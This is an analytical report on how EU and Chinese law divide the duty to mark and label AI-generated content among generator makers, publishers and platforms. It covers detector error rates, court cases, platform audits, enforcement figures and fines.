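The procedure doesn't depend on whether the content could fool anyone, so a video of a cartoon dragon also gets a label if its file contains a hidden record. The platform puts the label "around" the content, for example below the video player. A downloaded copy may not include that label, but the file should still contain the platform's data for the next platform to read.

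The measures don't specify what the next platform should do if the record shows only that someone suspected the content was AI-generated. The first step requires a record that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, so the next platform should probably repeat the suspicion. If it treated every record as proof, it would present another platform's wrong guesses as fact.

Article 2 limits the measures to services that fall under the Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI. A video app that selects clips for each user is clearly covered, but a small message board that shows posts in the order they arrive might not be. Article 7 requires app stores to ask developers whether an app offers generative AI services and, if it does, to check the developer's labelling documents.

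### How far the platform can trust each sign

When a user declares that a video is AI-made, the platform tells viewers only that it "may be". This seems odd, because the person who made a video usually knows best whether AI was involved. The caution makes some sense, because users can be mistaken, or can declare an authentic video AI-made to discredit it. But a hidden record can also be false, since the Chinese standard doesn't require a digital signature. If someone pastes a record into an authentic video, the platform will tell viewers that the video is AI-generated, and it may have no way of knowing otherwise.

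The second step depends on the user's honesty. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an AI-made video of his "new Maybach" in August 2025. Old friends then rang to ask for loans, though he actually owned a van. Wang told the state news agency that nobody would have believed the video a month later, when the measures were in force. That would be true only if his file still had its hidden record, he declared the video, or the platform's detector caught it.

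It is unclear how hard the platform must look for other traces. Article 6 expressly requires it to check the metadata, but for other traces the article only sets out what follows if the platform "detects" something. A platform could argue that it needs no detector, but that would be risky because the drafters had undeclared content in mind. According to Geopolitechs, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, said they gave considerable attention to what platforms should do with uploads that lack the required labels. The measures set no minimum accuracy for detection tools, and an unnamed lawyer told Geopolitechs that the tools' reliability could affect how responsibility is divided between the parties.

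This third step matters most for text, because text copied from a chatbot need not contain a hidden record. In March 2025, before the measures applied, someone surnamed Xu used an app's AI writing function to invent a story that a celebrity had gambled away his fortune, and spread it on several platforms. The police detained Xu for eight days, Geopolitechs reports. Under the new procedure, a platform would probably find no metadata in such a post, and a person spreading a rumour is unlikely to declare that AI wrote it. The platform would have to recognise machine-written text from its wording, which is difficult.

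### What EU law requires of large platforms

The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks, so a platform that strips the metadata from every upload does not breach the AI Act. The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk go further, but they apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. Article 34 requires these services to identify and assess systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate through disinformation. Article 35 requires them to adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

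Article 35(1)(k) names prominent marking as one possible measure. A platform can make deceptive images, audio and video distinguishable on its interface and give users an easy way to indicate them. The wording is close to the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, but the two rules work differently:

| | Article 50(4), AI Act | Article 35(1)(k), Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Deployers | Very large platforms and search engines |
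| How the content was made | With AI | With any tool |
| Who made it | A professional | Anyone |
| What it covers | Deep fakes and some published texts | Deceptive images, audio and video |
| Legal effect | Duty to label each item | One possible measure against a systemic risk |

The European Commission emphasises the first two differences. Suppose someone uses ordinary editing software to slow down a real recording of the mayor so that she sounds drunk. Article 50 doesn't apply, because no AI was involved, but a very large platform may have to deal with the recording as part of its work on disinformation. Article 50 also doesn't apply when a private person posts an AI-made fake, but the platform may still have to deal with it.

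Marking is only one possible measure, so a single missing label doesn't prove that the platform has broken the law. The platform could instead recommend deceptive videos to fewer people. But if it finds in its own assessment that fake videos threaten an election, it must act. Because the article expressly suggests marking, the platform would also need a good reason to reject it.

The AI Act makes this work easier, because reading a provider's mark takes less effort and is more reliable than guessing. According to the European Commission, the marks may enable very large platforms to detect and label AI-made content. The largest platforms have a reason to read the marks because of their obligations under the Digital Services Act. A forum with two million users doesn't have those obligations. If a private person posts the fake video of the mayor there, EU law doesn't require anyone to label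 it.

Smaller services must still process notices about illegal content, and labelling an unlawful video doesn't make it lawful. It is less clear whether a missing label can make a video illegal content. The Digital Services Act defines the term to include information that breaches EU law through its connection with an activity. The mayor could report an advertising agency's unlabelled deep fake of her, arguing that it meets this definition. She couldn't make that argument about a private person's video, because private people have no duty to label, but she might have a claim under defamation law.

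### When the platform generates content itself

A platform can be just a carrier for some videos and have duties of its own for others. It is the provider of any generator it offers under its own name, and the deployer of deep fakes its marketing staff make.

Automatic dubbing is a harder case. A platform might translate creators' videos and dub them in synthetic copies of their voices without asking them first. Under the European Commission's test, the deployer is whoever decides whether and for what purpose to use the system, so here it would probably be the platform. If creators have to switch dubbing on, they make that decision, and those who earn a regular income from their channels would probably be the deployers instead. The platform could avoid a dispute over who the deployer is by labelling every dubbed track.

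In China, a platform with its own AI generator must label and mark the generator's output and also check everything users upload from elsewhere.

### Why many flags are wrong

When a file has no mark and nobody declares it as AI-made, a platform can only look for traces of AI generation. Even a good detector will wrongly flag many files, because most uploads are authentic.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 50,000 are synthetic and lack metadata. For simplicity, we assume the other 950,000 are authentic. The platform's detector catches 90% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of the authentic ones.

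- It correctly flags 90% of 50,000 items, or 45,000.
- It misses the other 5,000.
- It wrongly flags 2% of 950,000 items, or 19,000.
- It flags 64,000 items in total, of which 19,000, or about 30%, are authentic.

The detector is wrong about only one authentic upload in fifty, but there are nineteen authentic uploads for every synthetic one. In general, if *p* is the synthetic share of uploads, *d* the share of synthetic items the detector catches and *f* the share of authentic items it wrongly flags, then:

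share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

Small changes to the assumptions have very different effects:

| Synthetic uploads per million | Caught | Authentic items wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 90% | 2% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 30% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 2% | 49,500 | 19,000 | 28% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 45,000 | 1,900 | 4% |
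| 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% makes the flags much more trustworthy, while catching nearly all the fakes hardly helps. The last row matters for platforms where AI-made content is rare, because most of the people they flag will have done nothing wrong.

A platform can usually reduce false flags by making its detector less sensitive, but it will miss more fakes. Neither Chinese nor EU law sets a limit for either kind of error. A Chinese platform that fears punishment for unlabelled content has reason to choose a sensitive detector and accept more false flags. The word "suspected" reduces the harm of a false flag, because viewers learn that the platform isn't sure. At the same 30% error rate, a platform that hides every flagged post would hide 19,000 authentic ones.

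Detectors can also be easy to fool. Indicator, an online publication on digital deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them. EBU Spotlight (2026) counts Meta and TikTok among the companies that had recently introduced detectors. Missed fakes may become more convincing if people expect every fake to have a label. EBU Spotlight wrote that all AI-generated or modified content in the EU must now be labelled, which is much broader than the real rule. Someone who believes this could mistake one of the 5,000 missed items for an authentic recording.

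### A human post flagged as AI in Beijing

A user surnamed Tang posted a text of about 200 words on a Chinese platform. He wrote that part-time work pays little but can broaden one's outlook, and advised people to learn to drive during their holidays. The platform classified the post as unlabelled AI-generated content, hid it and banned him for a day. He appealed to the platform without success, then sued it for breach of contract, saying he had written the text himself.

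The Beijing Internet Court ruled in Tang's favour, as National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. The court accepted that the platform could require users to label AI-made posts. The platform's announcement of that rule was part of the service agreement, so the platform could also review posts and act against violations. The court had to decide who should prove whether Tang had broken the rule.

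Users normally have to provide some initial evidence that a person made the work, such as a manuscript or source file. Tang had written his post on the spot, so he had none, and the court considered it unreasonable to demand any. Because the platform controlled the detector and judged its results, it had to give a reasonable explanation of why it thought the text was AI-made.

The platform gave the court the algorithm's official filing details, but the court could not establish how these related to the decision about Tang's post. The platform's human reviewers expected a human text to show strongly human emotions, a standard the court found unscientific and unconvincing. Many people give practical advice without much emotion. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

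The Beijing court published the case on 10 September 2025 as one of eight "typical cases", which offer guidance but do not bind other courts. China's Supreme People's Court had already named two of the eight as typical cases, but not this one, so its authority is limited. The case also concerned a breach of contract rather than the labelling measures, which had taken effect only on 1 September.

The platform's penalty went beyond what Article 6 requires. The article requires platforms to add a notice to suspected content, and does not mention hiding posts or banning users. If the platform had only labelled Tang's text "suspected AI-generated", his case would have been weaker, because the measures provide for that label. He could still have argued that the platform must explain its suspicion, especially if he lost readers because of the label.

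The ruling gives platforms good reason to keep the evidence behind each flag. A detector's score is unlikely to be enough if nobody can explain what it means for the flagged post. Users are safest if they keep drafts of anything longer than a quick reply.

In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act would require the platform to give Tang reasons for hiding his post and suspending his account, and to tell him whether it used automated tools. This requirement less certainly applies if the platform only labels the post and leaves it as visible as before.

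### What test posts show

Journalists have posted AI-made content on large Western platforms to test whether the platforms recognise it. These tests took place before Article 50 applied, so they measure how well the companies kept their own promises, not their compliance with EU law.

| Test | Material | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts with AI-made images and videos | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 correctly labelled, or 33% |
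| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video from OpenAI's Sora | Eight social platforms | One disclosure; all eight removed the metadata |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI-made images and videos | The same five as in October | 67% on LinkedIn and on Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 15 of 105 images on Instagram |

In the first audit, which took three weeks, Pinterest did best with 55%. Indicator found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and said labelling was still a work in progress.

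Washington Post reporters confirmed that their Sora video contained Content Credentials, the signed record of the C2PA standard, which named OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted the video with each platform's default settings. According to the newspaper's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only YouTube disclosed anything. Viewers had to click to expand the description to see its notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

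One clip is too little evidence to show how often a platform labels AI content in general. It is better evidence about metadata, because all eight platforms removed a record that the reporters knew was there. If someone had downloaded the clip from one platform and uploaded it to another, the second would have had no record to read. The Chinese measures address this problem by requiring platforms to add their own data. In the EU, a very large platform could still remove the record and say that it reduces the risk in another way.

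Some of the platforms had not promised to label this kind of clip. The Washington Post reports that TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials for AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at the software company Adobe, gave Indicator another possible explanation. He said many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

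By March 2026, every platform in Indicator's audit except Instagram had improved. Indicator made its test content with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that labelling depended on how the content was made, which device uploaded it and where. IPTC (2026) points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content correctly. Their lower overall scores therefore came from the Google and Meta content. The generators were partly at fault, since Meta apparently didn't add Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service.

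The EU's marking duty could improve these results without a new duty for platforms, if platforms read the marks. A later audit could test this by posting new files from the same generators after 2 December 2026, when the grace period for older systems ends. It should also include authentic photographs and videos, because Indicator counted how much AI-made content got a label, and a platform that labelled every upload as AI would have scored 100%.

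YouTube has changed how it labels videos since the March audit. According to its help page, it already labelled videos if creators declared AI use, if they were made with YouTube's own AI tools, or if Content Credentials showed that the entire video was AI-made, and in some cases creators could not remove the label. In May 2026 it began using automatic detection for videos whose creators had not said whether they used AI. It also moved the label for realistic content below the player, or onto the picture itself in short videos, as YouTube (2026) announced. Viewers still have to open the description to learn about AI in animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos.

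YouTube uses mostly the same sources of information as a Chinese platform, but it labels content prominently only when the content is realistic and AI has changed it significantly. For example, a cartoon dragon made with AI gets a discreet note on YouTube but a conspicuous one in China.

### Enforcement figures from China

The evidence on Chinese platforms consists mainly of enforcement figures. Xiong reports in *The Label Mandate* that authorities in Zhejiang province intercepted more than 25 million non-compliant items. Tencent acted against over 570 programs, and Weibo removed more than 4,800 items. Douyin has internal teams that compete to evade and improve its detection. Alibaba and Kuaishou have worked on systems to read and write the required metadata.

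These figures show that authorities and companies are active, but not how well the labels work. Weibo's 4,800 removals could be nearly all its unlabelled AI posts or a tiny fraction of them. The figures also don't show how many of the removed posts were human-made, like Tang's text. They count different things, so they can't be used to compare companies.

Chinese authorities hold platforms responsible for unlabelled content. On 12 February 2026, the country's internet regulator concluded several investigations into platforms that had spread AI-made content without the required labels, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026).

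The next day, the social media platform Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI-made posts that users had not labelled. It acted after users complained about realistic videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 model that impersonated public figures (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). The policy gives users a stronger reason to declare AI-made content than a label alone would. It also makes detection errors more harmful, since a person who filmed an authentic video could lose much of its audience if a detector wrongly flags it as AI-made.

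## One video under both laws: who answers for a missing label

A small production company in Warsaw runs a satire channel that earns advertising revenue. It uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of the serving finance minister singing that tax cuts for yacht owners will help everybody. The company posts the clip with the caption "AI-generated satire" below the player. A private user downloads the clip and reposts it without the caption, and a very large platform recommends it to millions of people. Suppose a company in Nanjing makes the same kind of clip about a Chinese minister, and a private user and a large platform there do the same.

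### The generator

In the EU, the generator's provider must mark the file and offer a detector, even though the clip is satire. If the file leaves the generator without a mark, the provider, not the Warsaw company, has broken the law. This now applies whatever the generator's age, because the transitional period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms.

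The company might also lose the mark, for example by exporting the clip from editing software that discards metadata. Article 50 doesn't forbid this, although the provider's terms of use may. The watermark should survive an ordinary export. If it doesn't, the provider may have failed to make its marks robust, but that is much harder to prove than a missing mark. Common EU technical standards for marking are still in preparation, according to the Chinese technology news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026). An authority therefore has no official test for the watermark.

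In China, the generator's operator must write the hidden record into the file. It must also put a visible label on the clip because the tool imitates faces and voices. The Nanjing company can ask for a copy without the visible label if it accepts the duty to add one later. If the company never asked and the label is missing, the operator is in breach. The operator must also review the request to generate the video, and many would refuse to show a serving minister singing.

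### The satire channel

The Warsaw company is a deployer because it uses the generator for its business. Some viewers would believe that the minister recorded the song, so the clip is a deep fake. The lighter disclosure rule should apply because people expect jokes on a satire channel, so the caption below the player is enough. If the company leaves out the caption, it alone is in breach. The clip would need the ordinary label if the minister also sang the real date and rate of a planned tax cut, because it would then inform viewers as well as amuse them.

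If an opposition party had ordered the clip and told the company to clone the minister's voice, the party could also be liable for the missing caption. The law firm Jones Walker says in *Label Me This* (2026) that a brand is probably a deployer if it selects the tools, sets parameters or directs the use of AI, and the same reasoning could apply to the party.

When the Nanjing company posts the clip, it must declare that the clip is AI-made and use the platform's own labelling tool. Its caption doesn't meet this requirement, however clear it is. Even if the company labels the clip perfectly, it could still face a claim over the minister's likeness or break the ban on content that harms the country's image.

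### The repost

The private user in the EU has no duty to label the clip, both because he didn't use the AI system and because he acted privately. The first reason would also cover a newspaper or a political party that reposted the clip, although other laws might apply to them.

The Warsaw company has probably complied and is probably not responsible for the repost. Anyone who posts a funny clip on an open platform can foresee that people will copy it, but the company only has to take proportionate steps to keep its label visible, and it can't control a stranger. It would still be wise to put a small "AI" icon in a corner of the picture, which is easy to add and survives most copying.

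In China, a person who re-uploads the clip is publishing AI-generated content and must declare it. The labelling measures make no exception for people who didn't make the content. They don't cover the case where he believes the minister really sang, and it is hard to see how he could declare something he doesn't know. If he only uses the share button, the platform's original notice should stay attached, so he has little to declare. If he cuts a visible label out of the picture, he breaches the ban on removing labels.

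### The platform

The European platform has no duty under Article 50 as long as it only carries the clip, and one unlabelled song doesn't put it in breach of the Digital Services Act.

The Chinese platform must read the file's metadata and tell viewers that the clip is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing and the user hasn't declared anything, the platform depends on its detector.

| What is missing | Who is in breach in the EU | Who is in breach in China |
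|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark in the generator's output | Provider of the generator | Operator of the generator |
| Visible label in the generator's output | Nobody | Operator, unless the company asked for a clean copy |
| Label on the satire channel | Production company | Production company |
| Label on the repost | Nobody | Private user, if he uploaded the clip himself |
| Platform's notice, although the file has a hidden mark | Nobody under Article 50 | Platform |
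| Platform's notice, when the mark has gone and nobody declared the clip | Nobody under Article 50 | Unclear; the platform, if its detector reacted and it did nothing |

The fourth row matters most to viewers because millions of people in the EU may see the minister's song without a label even though every party has obeyed Article 50.

### Who supervises whom in the EU

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50, so the Polish authority would deal with the Warsaw company's missing caption. The generator's provider may have a different supervisor. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has exclusive competence over a provider in two situations:

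- The provider's system runs on a general-purpose model that the provider itself, or another company in the same group, developed.
- The system is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. If the generator comes from the company that trained its general-purpose model, the AI Office handles the missing mark and the Polish authority handles the missing caption. If it comes from a small firm that built an app on somebody else's model, a national authority handles the mark as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions, which face lower fines (up to EUR 750,000).

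A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter. The authority must name the provider and give reasons, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. That timeline may be reasonable for a generator that never marks anything, but it is too slow to help anyone watching the minister's song this week.

The 2026 amendments, published in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, give the AI Office detailed powers. It can demand documents, enter business premises in the EU and order access to the AI system. Before it decides that a company has broken the law, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, such as adding a watermark by a certain date, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. If the company ignores a decision, the AI Office can impose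 daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines, and name the companies.

Anyone who has grounds to think that a provider or deployer has breached Article 50 may complain to the competent authority. The minister shown in the video could report the Warsaw company, and so could an ordinary viewer. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) mentions a special complaint tool for systems under the AI Office's supervision. A complaint about the private reposter would fail because he has no duty to breach. The AI Act gives no compensation, so the minister would have to seek damages under other laws, such as those on defamation or the use of his image.

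The right to complain is of little use in a country without a functioning authority. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can open infringement proceedings against any that did not. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference website on the Act, only nine of the 27 states had designated both required authorities by 17 June 2026: the market surveillance authority and the one that oversees certification bodies. Twelve had made only some of the designations, and six had made none. Some have presumably made the missing designations since then.

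Poland's AI supervisory office began work on 28 October 2026, 凤凰网科技 reports, citing the Polish digital ministry. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and fine them. The article calls it the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up. That seems to conflict with the fact that nine states had already designated theirs, unless it means the first new office opened for the purpose.

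### How large the fines can be

For a breach of Article 50, the maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For larger companies the higher of the two amounts applies, and for small and medium-sized firms the lower:

- larger company: maximum = the higher of EUR 15 million and 0.03 × turnover
- small or medium-sized firm: maximum = the lower of EUR 15 million and 0.03 × turnover

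If the generator's provider has an annual turnover of EUR 2 billion, its maximum fine is 3% of that, or EUR 60 million, because the limit is the higher of 3% and EUR 15 million. If the Warsaw company has a turnover of EUR 10 million, its maximum is EUR 300,000, because the special rule for small firms uses the lower of the two amounts. Without that rule, the company could be fined EUR 15 million for a missing caption, one and a half times its annual turnover.

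The two amounts are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million. Below that figure, it makes a large difference whether the cap is the higher or the lower amount. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the limits for small and medium-sized firms but have fewer than 750 employees.

| Company | Turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
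| Larger company | EUR 2 billion | EUR 60 million | EUR 60 million |
| Larger company | EUR 300 million | EUR 9 million | EUR 15 million |
| Small mid-cap | EUR 100 million | EUR 3 million | EUR 3 million (EUR 15 million before the amendments) |
| Small firm | EUR 10 million | EUR 300,000 | EUR 300,000 |

These are upper limits, and the fine for a first offence over one satirical clip should be far lower. The authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted deliberately and whether it cooperated. The amended Act also allows national penalties to include warnings and non-monetary measures. A warning seems most likely for a company that forgot one caption and added it on request. A provider that left millions of files unmarked to save money would have a much weaker excuse.

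A sexual deep fake of the minister would be treated differently, because since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned using AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine for breaking that ban is EUR 35 million or 7% of turnover. 凤凰网科技 points out that some Chinese news reports wrongly gave the 7% figure as the penalty for missing marks.

### What signing the Code changes

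If the Warsaw company has signed the Code, the Polish authority would mainly check whether the caption contains the letters "AI" and whether the company has documented its labelling practice. If the caption is missing, the company has broken both the Code and the law, though its other commitments may reduce the fine. The European Commission says a signatory can opt out of individual sections, but it then has to prove compliance in those areas as a non-signatory would.

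The European Commission explains that if a company hasn't signed the Code, each national authority judges for itself whether the company's own method is adequate. An advertising group that uses its own symbol instead of the letters "AI" could therefore satisfy the authority in Warsaw but not the one in Madrid. The Code is most valuable to companies that work in many countries. A satire channel with one national audience gains less, though it can copy the Code's methods without signing.

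By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. Signatories of the providers' section include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI, which all offer image generators or the models behind them, are not on the list. They have the same legal duties as signatories wherever Article 50 applies to them.

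The deployers are more varied and include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, advertising agencies in the McCann network and the European Court of Auditors. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have signed the Code only as providers, so if their marketing departments make deep fakes, they can't rely on it to show that the labels are adequate.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many generators mark their output. The European Commission lets model makers and sellers of marking technology sign the providers' section, although they may have no duty under Article 50. About half of the July signatories were small and recent companies. The list also can't show whether the signatories have kept their promises.

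### No known EU penalty so far

As of early December 2026, no fine or formal investigation under Article 50 is publicly known. The rules have applied for only four months, and some authorities are newer still. National authorities may have opened cases without announcing them. It is not yet clear how strictly they will treat a missing caption or how they will interpret "evidently" satirical.

The European Commission took its clearest recent action against AI fakes under a different law, the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that make nude images of real people, The Brussels Times reports. The requests concern the spread of illegal tools, so they don't indicate how authorities will handle an unlabelled but lawful video. They show, however, that the Commission can question large distributors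 on the first day of a new rule, while a case against each small app would take much longer.

### How China penalises a missing label

Neither the deep synthesis provisions nor the labelling measures contain fines, so a Chinese authority can impose one only under another law. It can penalise the generator's operator through the 2023 generative AI measures, which require labels on generated images and videos. Under Article 21 of those measures, the authority first applies any penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes. If these contain no penalty for the breach, the authority can warn the operator, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the operator refuses or the breach is serious, the authority can suspend the service.

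China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI covers support for research, ethical norms and closer monitoring of risks, but it contains no labelling duty. The higher fines matter more. An online service that fails to stop and report prohibited information now faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious, and the responsible managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan personally. Authorities can also close a website or app or revoke the company's licence.

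These fines apply only to prohibited information, and a missing label doesn't make a lawful clip prohibited. If the authorities regard the Nanjing clip as a harmless song without a label, the obvious response is a warning and an order to add one. If they regard it as a rumour about tax policy or an insult to the state, the platform that failed to remove it risks the much larger penalties, even if the clip is labelled. Misjudging the content is therefore riskier for a platform than missing the label, and deleting the clip is the safest choice.

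Ten million yuan is roughly EUR 1.2 million, far below the EUR 60 million that a large provider could face in the EU. But a few weeks' suspension could cost a popular app more than that. A Chinese authority can order a suspension without calculating the company's turnover.

The production company and the reposter are more likely to lose their accounts or their audience. The police become involved if the clip breaks another law, as they did over Xu's AI-written rumour about a celebrity. An unlabelled joke that deceives nobody is unlikely to lead to detention, but the company can't be confident of avoiding it if many people believe the minister announced the tax cut.

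### What the Chinese enforcement figures measure

The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces its rules largely through campaigns, in which it tells platforms and local regulators to look for certain problems for a few months and then publishes totals. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In June it announced that the first phase had led to action against more than 3,500 AI products and more than 3,700 accounts, and the removal of more than 960,000 items. The products included apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones) and AI agents.

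Besides missing labels, that phase targeted face-swapping and voice-cloning tools that worked without consent, tutorials for making such tools, and weak control of training data. The figures also predate the labelling measures, so they reflect the older, vaguer duties of the 2022 provisions.

The regulator's 2026 figures also don't separate labelling failures from other violations. Its November notice on the impersonation of public figures is the closest match for the singing minister, but the 3,961 accounts that platforms penalised could include some that labelled their fake celebrities correctly. The four-month campaign of 2026 covered fake news and unauthorised cloning as well as labelling.

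The totals show that Chinese regulators act against large numbers of AI-made fakes, which no EU authority has yet done under Article 50. But they don't show how often anyone in China is punished for a missing label alone. The closest evidence is the regulator's investigations of platforms in February 2026, which dealt specifically with missing labels.

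## Arguments over who should carry the duty

Both laws divide the work among several parties, so the dispute is mainly about who should be held responsible when viewers get no sign that content is artificial. There are arguments for choosing the maker of the generating system, whoever publishes the content, or the platform that carries it. All three arguments depend on labels helping viewers, which experiments only partly support.

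### The maker

1. All of a generator's output passes through its maker's software before anyone else receives it.
2. The maker can therefore mark every item automatically and at low cost.
3. Publishers and platforms handle only part of the output, and would first have to work out which content is AI-made.
4. A mark lets people check later whether AI made the content.
5. The duty should therefore fall on the maker.

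The European Commission accepts this reasoning for marks. Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, holds a similar view, according to Geopolitechs. He describes an international shift from reviewing content after it is generated to building in controls during generation. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who counted how many generators mark their images, would go further and build the marks into the underlying models.

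The maker of an AI system has full control over it only while it runs on the maker's own servers. If people can download the system, they can remove the step that adds the mark, and those who want to deceive others have the strongest reason to do so.

Metadata is also cheaper to add than watermarks, but it is easily lost. Another difficulty, Barata Mir points out, is that a watermark everyone can detect may be less secure. If journalists can check videos with a public detector, forgers can use it to test edits until the watermark disappears.

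Even an intact mark doesn't show whether a picture is being used to deceive. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely. The same picture could illustrate a first-aid leaflet without deceiving anyone, and its mark would be identical. Barata Mir therefore wants to keep the question of whether AI made something separate from the question of whether it is true, for which he recommends fact-checking and similar tools.

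The maker's duty is worth keeping despite these objections, because only the maker can mark content at the source and some marks are better than none. But the duty isn't enough by itself, since it doesn't reach people who avoid marks on purpose.

### The publisher

1. The same synthetic clip can be a joke, an illustration or a fraud, depending on its caption, setting and audience.
2. The publisher knows the purpose of the clip and chooses the caption and setting.
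3. The maker and the platform do not know the purpose.
4. Only the publisher can therefore tell satire from fraud and choose a suitable label.
5. The duty should therefore fall on the publisher.

The European Commission takes this approach to visible labels, which it leaves to deployers. Barata Mir, who would keep liability with users instead of platforms, also wants the lighter rule for creative works read broadly enough to include advertisements. The industry association CCIA, which published his paper, represents the kind of company that a duty on platforms would burden, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

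The earthquake picture supports the point about context, because the maker of the image generator couldn't have known how someone would use it. But the publisher's knowledge of the purpose matters less than the argument implies, because the test in EU law is how a deep fake appears to its audience, regardless of intent. An outsider can often judge that from the caption and the setting. The publisher's real advantage is that he has to assess only a few clips, which he knows well, while a platform would have to assess millions.

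The weakest part of the argument is its claim that people who know a clip is fake should have to label it, because those who know it is a fraud are the least likely to do so. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held five focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the US, who for this reason were especially critical of systems that rely on users to declare AI content.

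Honest publishers may also hesitate to label AI content. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how social media platforms label AI content under EU law, cites studies in which people engaged less with labelled posts. That would give anyone who earns money from views a reason to leave the label out.

Defenders of putting the duty on the publisher can reply that it still helps against liars, because an authority has to prove only that the label is missing. This works against a company with an address, but not against private persons in the EU, because EU law exempts them. China's labelling measures do cover private persons. If the EU covered them too, fraudsters would still not label their fakes, but authorities could act on the missing label alone. However, millions of people could then face penalties for forgetting to label a harmless clip. The argument for this duty is therefore good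 when the publisher is a business and much weaker when it is an anonymous account.

### The platform

1. On social media, the platform is the last party to handle content before people see it.
2. Every upload passes through the platform, including content without a mark or a label.
3. The platform can add a notice that all its viewers see, whoever made the content.
4. A duty on the platform therefore reaches fakes that the other duties miss.
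5. The platform should therefore carry the duty.

Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, defends the Chinese version of this idea, in which platforms share the work with everyone else involved, from the production of content to its use. According to Geopolitechs, Zhang says the aims are to stop as much false and harmful information as possible without disturbing users, and to make content easier to trace. Höltervennhoff and colleagues urge platforms that rely only on users' declarations to reconsider, but do not propose a law. The European Commission only encourages platforms to share the work.

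A Chinese example shows the appeal of giving platforms the duty. Videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, received more than 120 million views during the National Day holiday in 2024. In them he seemed to complain about traffic jams and insult people. Authorities would have needed a long time to find everyone who uploaded the videos, but platforms could have added a notice to every copy they recognised.

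Copies that have lost their marks are hard to recognise as AI-made, because even a good detector flags many authentic posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Meta hurriedly changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that their images had been wrongly flagged.

Fear of penalties may also lead platforms to label too much. Barata Mir warns that labels will lose their meaning if they appear on most of what people see online. He adds that people may take a label as a sign of bad intent, which could discredit activists who use synthetic images openly.

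The most serious objection is that if platforms must inspect every upload for traces of AI, a government can pressure them to look for other things too. China already requires platforms to remove altered versions of classic dramas that deceive nobody. Participants in the focus groups also raised abuse of power as a central concern. Defenders can answer that this pressure comes from China's content rules, not its labeling rules, and that a country could require notices without requiring removals.

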